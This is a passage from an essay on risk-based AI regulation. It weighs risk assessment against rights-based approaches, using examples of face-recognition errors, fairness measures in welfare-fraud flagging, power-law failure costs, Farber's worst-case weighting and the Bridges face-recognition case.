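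The United States also deals with military AI separately. In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. Systems that agencies adopt under it should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and the government supervises its own compliance.

Singapore's 2020 framework did not cover the risk of catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on a company that depends heavily on AI. This omission was easier to defend when few companies depended on AI that much. The 2026 edition for agents recommends narrow permissions and closed environments, which would limit what an attacker could do through an agent. A company that has handed most of its work to agents would also need a way to keep operating without them.

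## Can harms to rights be handled as risks?

Even if legislators added licences, damages and appeals to the rules on AI, they could still treat every harm as a risk that a society may accept in return for a benefit. But a right, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, belongs to an individual, and a government usually can't override it just because other people would gain. Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, but warns that it brings "policy baggage", meaning practices and weaknesses carried over from fields such as chemicals.

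### Counted errors and uncounted surveillance

Companies and regulators work hardest on harms they can measure, because a number gives them a target and a way to check whether they have met it. Some serious harms to rights have no agreed measure. If both statements are true, a company can follow a risk process carefully and still neglect some of its product's worst effects.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk. Farber calls a policy of ignoring all harms whose risk can't be quantified "literally a recipe for disaster".

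Face recognition raises the same problem. Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 passers-by a day who aren't on any watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 of them:

wrong matches per day = 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

Software with a tenth of the error rate would cut this to one a day, and a laboratory test would show the improvement. But the police would still scan 100,000 people, and some of them might stop going to a mosque or a demonstration because they expect the cameras to recognise them. Error rates don't measure this harm. Better software could even make it worse, since police who trust the matches have a reason to install more cameras.

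Kaminski similarly distinguishes privacy harms that can be observed and counted, such as identity theft, from those that can't, such as a loss of dignity or autonomy. It is hard to see how a developer would test for a loss of dignity against the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

Researchers can measure some effects of surveillance indirectly. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. A city could similarly compare attendance at demonstrations before and after it installed cameras. This would detect a drop in attendance, but not the discomfort of people who still came.

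Risk assessment doesn't have to be numerical either. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, whom Kaminski cites, argues that risk regulation can and should protect human rights. In his method, assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on verbal scales such as low, medium and high. They don't add the ratings together, so a large gain in safety can't cancel out a severe loss of privacy. An assessor could therefore rate the cameras' effect on freedom of assembly as high without putting a number on it. But another assessor might disagree about what counts as high, and a company would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

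Studying completed assessments could settle much of this dispute. For each harm listed, a researcher could check whether the developer changed the product because of it. If developers fixed most of the harms they had counted but few of those they had only described, the objection would be right. Such a study would be difficult for an academic because the files are private, but an EU authority could demand them.

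### Policy choices presented as science

Some questions sound scientific but need a value judgement to answer, and few people outside the field can tell the judgement from the science. An official who wants to avoid criticism can therefore present a policy choice as a scientific finding. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argued that American agencies had done this for decades, sometimes deliberately.

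An agency might first decide that a chemical should harm no more than one person in a million, which is openly a policy choice. It then has to find the concentration that keeps harm to that level. For formaldehyde, experiments could establish how high doses affected the number of nasal tumours in laboratory mice, but not what low doses do to people, so someone had to choose how to extrapolate from one to the other. Kaminski describes a similar step for carcinogens in food, where regulators converted animal results to people using a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but which they had arrived at more by intuition.

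Wagner blames the charade for delay as well as secrecy, arguing that experts kept looking for a scientific answer to a policy question. Under laws that required them to rely on science, agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the necessary standards by 1987. Laws that based limits on the available technology produced about three times as many standards over the same length of time.

Fairness in AI also mixes mathematics with policy. Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to choose claims for investigation in two districts with 1,000 claimants each:

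| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 60% | 60% |
| Share of fraud caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 10% | 4.4% |

The developer can call the program fair because a flag is equally reliable in both districts. An honest claimant in district A can answer that the program is more than twice as likely to flag them as an honest claimant in district B. A simple identity connects these figures:

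share of honest claimants flagged = (fraudulent claims / honest claims) × (honest claims flagged / fraudulent claims flagged) × share of fraud caught

The share of honest claimants flagged is 200/800 × 80/120 × 60%, or 10%, in district A and 100/900 × 40/60 × 60%, or 4.4%, in district B. The last two factors are the same in both districts because flags are equally reliable and the program catches the same share of fraud. The first factor differs because the fraud rates differ, so the result must differ too. The two results would be equal only if the program never flagged an honest claimant or caught no fraud.

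The agency could insist on equal error rates instead. If the program flagged 10% of honest claimants in district B and still caught 60% of the fraud, it would flag 90 honest people and 60 fraudsters there, so only 40% of its flags would be right. The loan program that approved equal shares of reliable borrowers in two ethnic groups had a similar problem with its approvals, which were less accurate for one group.

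As with the loans, the agency can't choose a measure from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how it weighs wasted investigations against the burden on honest people. The fraud rates may also reflect earlier decisions about where to inspect, since inspectors who checked district A more often would have found more fraud there. Lawyers also disagree about the more basic question of what equality requires. Some think it means treating everyone the same, while others think the law should also correct the disadvantages that equal treatment leaves in place.

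This objection applies to hiding the choice, not to measuring. Wagner proposed making agencies separate the science from the policy and having courts check that they had done so accurately. The welfare agency could publish both measures and name the official who chose between them. Measurement would help the public because a caseworker who picks claims by instinct also distributes the burden between districts, but nobody can see how.

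The remedy fits private companies less well, because they don't usually have to justify their choices in court. It also depends on somebody recognising that a technical-looking number, such as the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models, is a choice. Ebers considers that threshold a political compromise.

A researcher could test how often AI risk assessments hide developers' decisions by giving completed assessments to outside readers and asking which fairness measure the developer had rejected, and why. If most readers couldn't tell, the assessments would be hiding a decision that the people affected have reason to dispute.

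### Whether to use the system at all

A risk process usually starts after somebody has proposed a system. Each step is then meant to make the system acceptable, so people may never ask whether to build it. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls this kind of approach "techno-correctionist" because the aim is to correct a technology so that people can use it.

In criminal sentencing, courts use statistical scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Eaglin is concerned that these scores move judges away from a moral judgement of the individual and towards statistics about a population. Developers can make the scores more accurate and less biased, but greater accuracy wouldn't remove this concern and might encourage judges to rely on the scores more.

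The objection applies only partly to these instruments. The Singapore and NIST frameworks both advise organisations to consider doing without AI, though Singapore's framework bases that decision on cost, so a profitable system that treats people badly could pass. EU legislators banned a few uses themselves, but Article 9 of the AI Act does not include a step for considering whether to do without AI in the rest. The question of whether to use AI at all therefore comes up mostly in the voluntary frameworks, where no authority can enforce the answer.

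Companies do sometimes abandon a system that works badly. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of Amazon, which dropped an experimental hiring program after finding that it favoured men. The program had learned from records in which most applicants were male. Eaglin's objection, however, concerns systems that may do exactly what their developers intended, and companies have much less reason to drop those.

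Human rights law has a better test for such systems. A government that interferes with a right such as privacy generally has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate, and its case is weaker if a less intrusive method exists. Police who wanted to scan a crowd for one suspect would have to explain why officers with a photograph wouldn't be enough. Legislators could add a similar step to Article 9, at least for policing and welfare.

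Organisations could test whether the existing advice has any effect by recording how many proposed systems they dropped, or replaced with something simpler, after an assessment. They would have to count early proposals as well as finished products, because a manager may reject a bad idea before the paperwork starts. If they refused none of several hundred proposals, the step would look like a formality.

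### Failures that nobody listed

An assessor can't rate a harm that nobody has thought of. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate how likely something is, from uncertainty, where they can't. Risk regulation has better tools for risk in this sense than for uncertainty.

Farber (2009), in *Thoughts About the Future of Nuclear Power*, points out that the plutonium in nuclear waste will be dangerous for 250,000 years. Scientists may be able to model the rock at some storage sites over that period, but nobody knows how to model human society that far ahead. People might forget what is buried there and drill into it, so even an excellent assessment of the geology could miss the way the waste eventually hurts someone.

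A court can make regulators look further ahead, though it cannot increase how much anyone can know about the distant future. In 2012 a US appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must assess the long-term risks of storing waste at or near power plants. According to Matos, in *Thousands of Half-Lives to Go*, the commission's draft response fundamentally changed a position it had held for thirty years.

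AI systems can surprise people even over short periods, because they interact with users, institutions and other software, and the effects can amplify themselves. Farber illustrates feedback with a microphone near a loudspeaker. If there is already a little feedback, turning the volume down slightly helps a little, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. Losses in complex systems often roughly follow a power law, with many small losses and a few enormous ones.

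Suppose 1,000 AI failures each cost at least $1 million, and the number of failures above a given cost falls tenfold each time the cost rises tenfold. The typical pattern would be:

| Cost of each failure | Number of failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | About $2.3 billion |
| $10 million to $100 million | 90 | About $2.3 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 9 | About $2.3 billion |
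| More than $1 billion | 1 | At least $1 billion, with no upper limit |

Nine large failures can do as much damage as nine hundred small ones, and a single failure could do more than all the others combined. People's heights don't vary this much, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. A regulator with records of only 100 failures would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none that caused more than $100 million in damage, and might conclude that failures that large don't happen.

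Some dangers have no past records. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, includes runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify because they may be unprecedented. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues more generally that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than risks. Article 9 of the EU AI Act relies on monitoring after release to deal with risks that nobody foresaw. This works if the provider can still correct the fault, but not if the first failure does irreversible damage.

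Farber proposes a rule for deciding without probabilities. Officials choose the worst and best outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight, α, to give the worst:

weighted harm = α × harm in the worst case + (1 − α) × harm in the best case

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let AI agents run its electricity grid. In the worst case it loses $100 billion, and in the best case it saves $20 billion, which counts as a harm of −$20 billion. If α, the weight on the worst case, is 0.1, the weighted harm is −$8 billion, so the country should go ahead. If α is 0.3, the weighted harm is $16 billion, so it shouldn't. The decision changes when α passes one-sixth. Farber applies the rule to climate change, where it supports strong precautions, and to nanotechnology, where large potential benefits make it more permissive.

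The rule makes officials state how pessimistic they are, which makes it harder for them to pass off policy choices as science. But they still have to decide which worst case is plausible, and they could get almost any answer by choosing a different one. The calculation also leaves out failures that nobody has imagined.

Regulators could use incident reports to judge how serious this problem is for AI, by checking whether providers had listed each serious failure before release. If providers had listed most of them, regulators should press them to act on their lists. If not, regulators should rely more on precautions that work whatever the cause of a failure, such as gradual release, narrow permissions and a tested way to manage without the system.

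### Making companies manage what regulators can't specify

Coglianese and Crum argue for risk regulation because AI is so varied. A fixed rule works when a regulator knows in advance what a safe product looks like. AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that, and its developers usually know more about it than officials do. Coglianese and Crum therefore think the law should require each company to run its own risk management cycle, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act does. They compare this approach, called management-based regulation, to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects others only while somebody holds it.

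Their example of a bad fixed rule is a ban on using race in AI models, because a model could still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race. They also describe how a model meant to read chest X-rays might rely instead on timestamps in the corners of the images. Legislators are unlikely to write a rule about timestamps, but a company that has to examine how its model works might notice the problem. They suggest that an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more testing at night before its fatal crash in Tempe.

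They accept some fixed rules. Where a danger is well understood, a law could require a specific response, such as having a chatbot give crisis line details to someone who asks how to harm themselves. Management duties would then cover the dangers that have no specific rule.

They also cite studies from other fields, which found less toxic air pollution in American states that required pollution prevention planning, and less foodborne illness after food-safety planning rules came in. This evidence is an advantage over arguments from principle. The studies support planning for harms that are easy to measure, such as pollution and illness, but they provide little evidence about harms to dignity or freedom of assembly.

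The main danger, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, is that companies will "go through the motions", so somebody has to audit them. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that in data protection, companies have built symbols of compliance in place of real privacy protection. Employers in New York published few audits, which is a similar reason for doubt. However, the improvements that followed *Gender Shades* suggest that outside testing and publicity can change what companies build, though documentation that companies keep private may not have the same effect.

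The EU's high-risk rules will allow a better test of assessments from December 2027, when they will apply to AI that prices life and health insurance but not to AI that prices car insurance. Researchers could compare how both kinds of system change around that date, including their error rates for different groups and the number of projects insurers abandon. If the regulated systems improved no faster, the case for assessments would be much weaker. But insurers might apply the same process to all their products, which would hide a real effect.

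### Starting from context or from rights

Some scholars accept risk regulation but think the EU applies too much of it to each system. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, objects that the Act treats AI systems as alike and gives every high-risk system the same package of duties. Park would instead set different aims for five kinds of task, shown here with an example of each:

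| Kind of task | Example | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Driving a car | Safety |
| Allocative | Shortlisting job applicants | Fairness and explainability |
| Punitive | Predicting reoffending | Accuracy and explainability |
| Cognitive | Recognising a face | Accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | Writing text | Preventing infringement and misuse |

This would spare the developer of a hiring tool some work that has little to do with hiring. It would also make products easier to compare, since Park wants international standards to measure each aim. But a short list can leave out important aims, such as fairness, which isn't listed for punitive systems even though unequal error rates can matter as much in a courtroom as in an office. Police face recognition could also belong to two categories.

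Britain left existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) reports criticism that this could lead to inconsistency and weak enforcement. Comparing how several regulators handled similar complaints would show whether they were adapting to context or just disagreeing.

The campaign group Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights instead of risks. On this view, companies have to respect people's rights no matter how low their product's risk category is.

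Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in public. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this use had been unlawful, and it didn't need to measure the effect of the surveillance to do so. The force had given officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, its data protection impact assessment was deficient, and it hadn't done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

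But the court also found that the interference with Bridges's privacy was proportionate, reasoning that a negligible effect on one person didn't become more serious because the cameras had affected many others too. A regulator looking at the whole city could reasonably have disagreed, since risk regulation is designed to count small effects on many people. Courts that assess rights one person at a time can overlook a harm spread thinly across a population, though regulators who assess risk can also overlook a severe harm to one person.

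Rights also mainly help people who are able to use them. Bridges knew about the cameras and had the support of the campaign group Liberty. An honest assessment also protects people who don't know that software has scanned them, or who can't afford to sue. To see which approach finds more faults in practice, researchers could take known faults in AI systems and record whether a developer's assessment, an inspection or a complaint first revealed each one.

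Governments can combine the two. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires countries that join to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to provide for assessing and reducing risks to those rights. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. For police cameras, this suggests that legislators should first decide whether the police may scan crowds at all, and for what purposes. Developers and police would then reduce errors in the uses that remain legal, and people like Bridges could still go to court.
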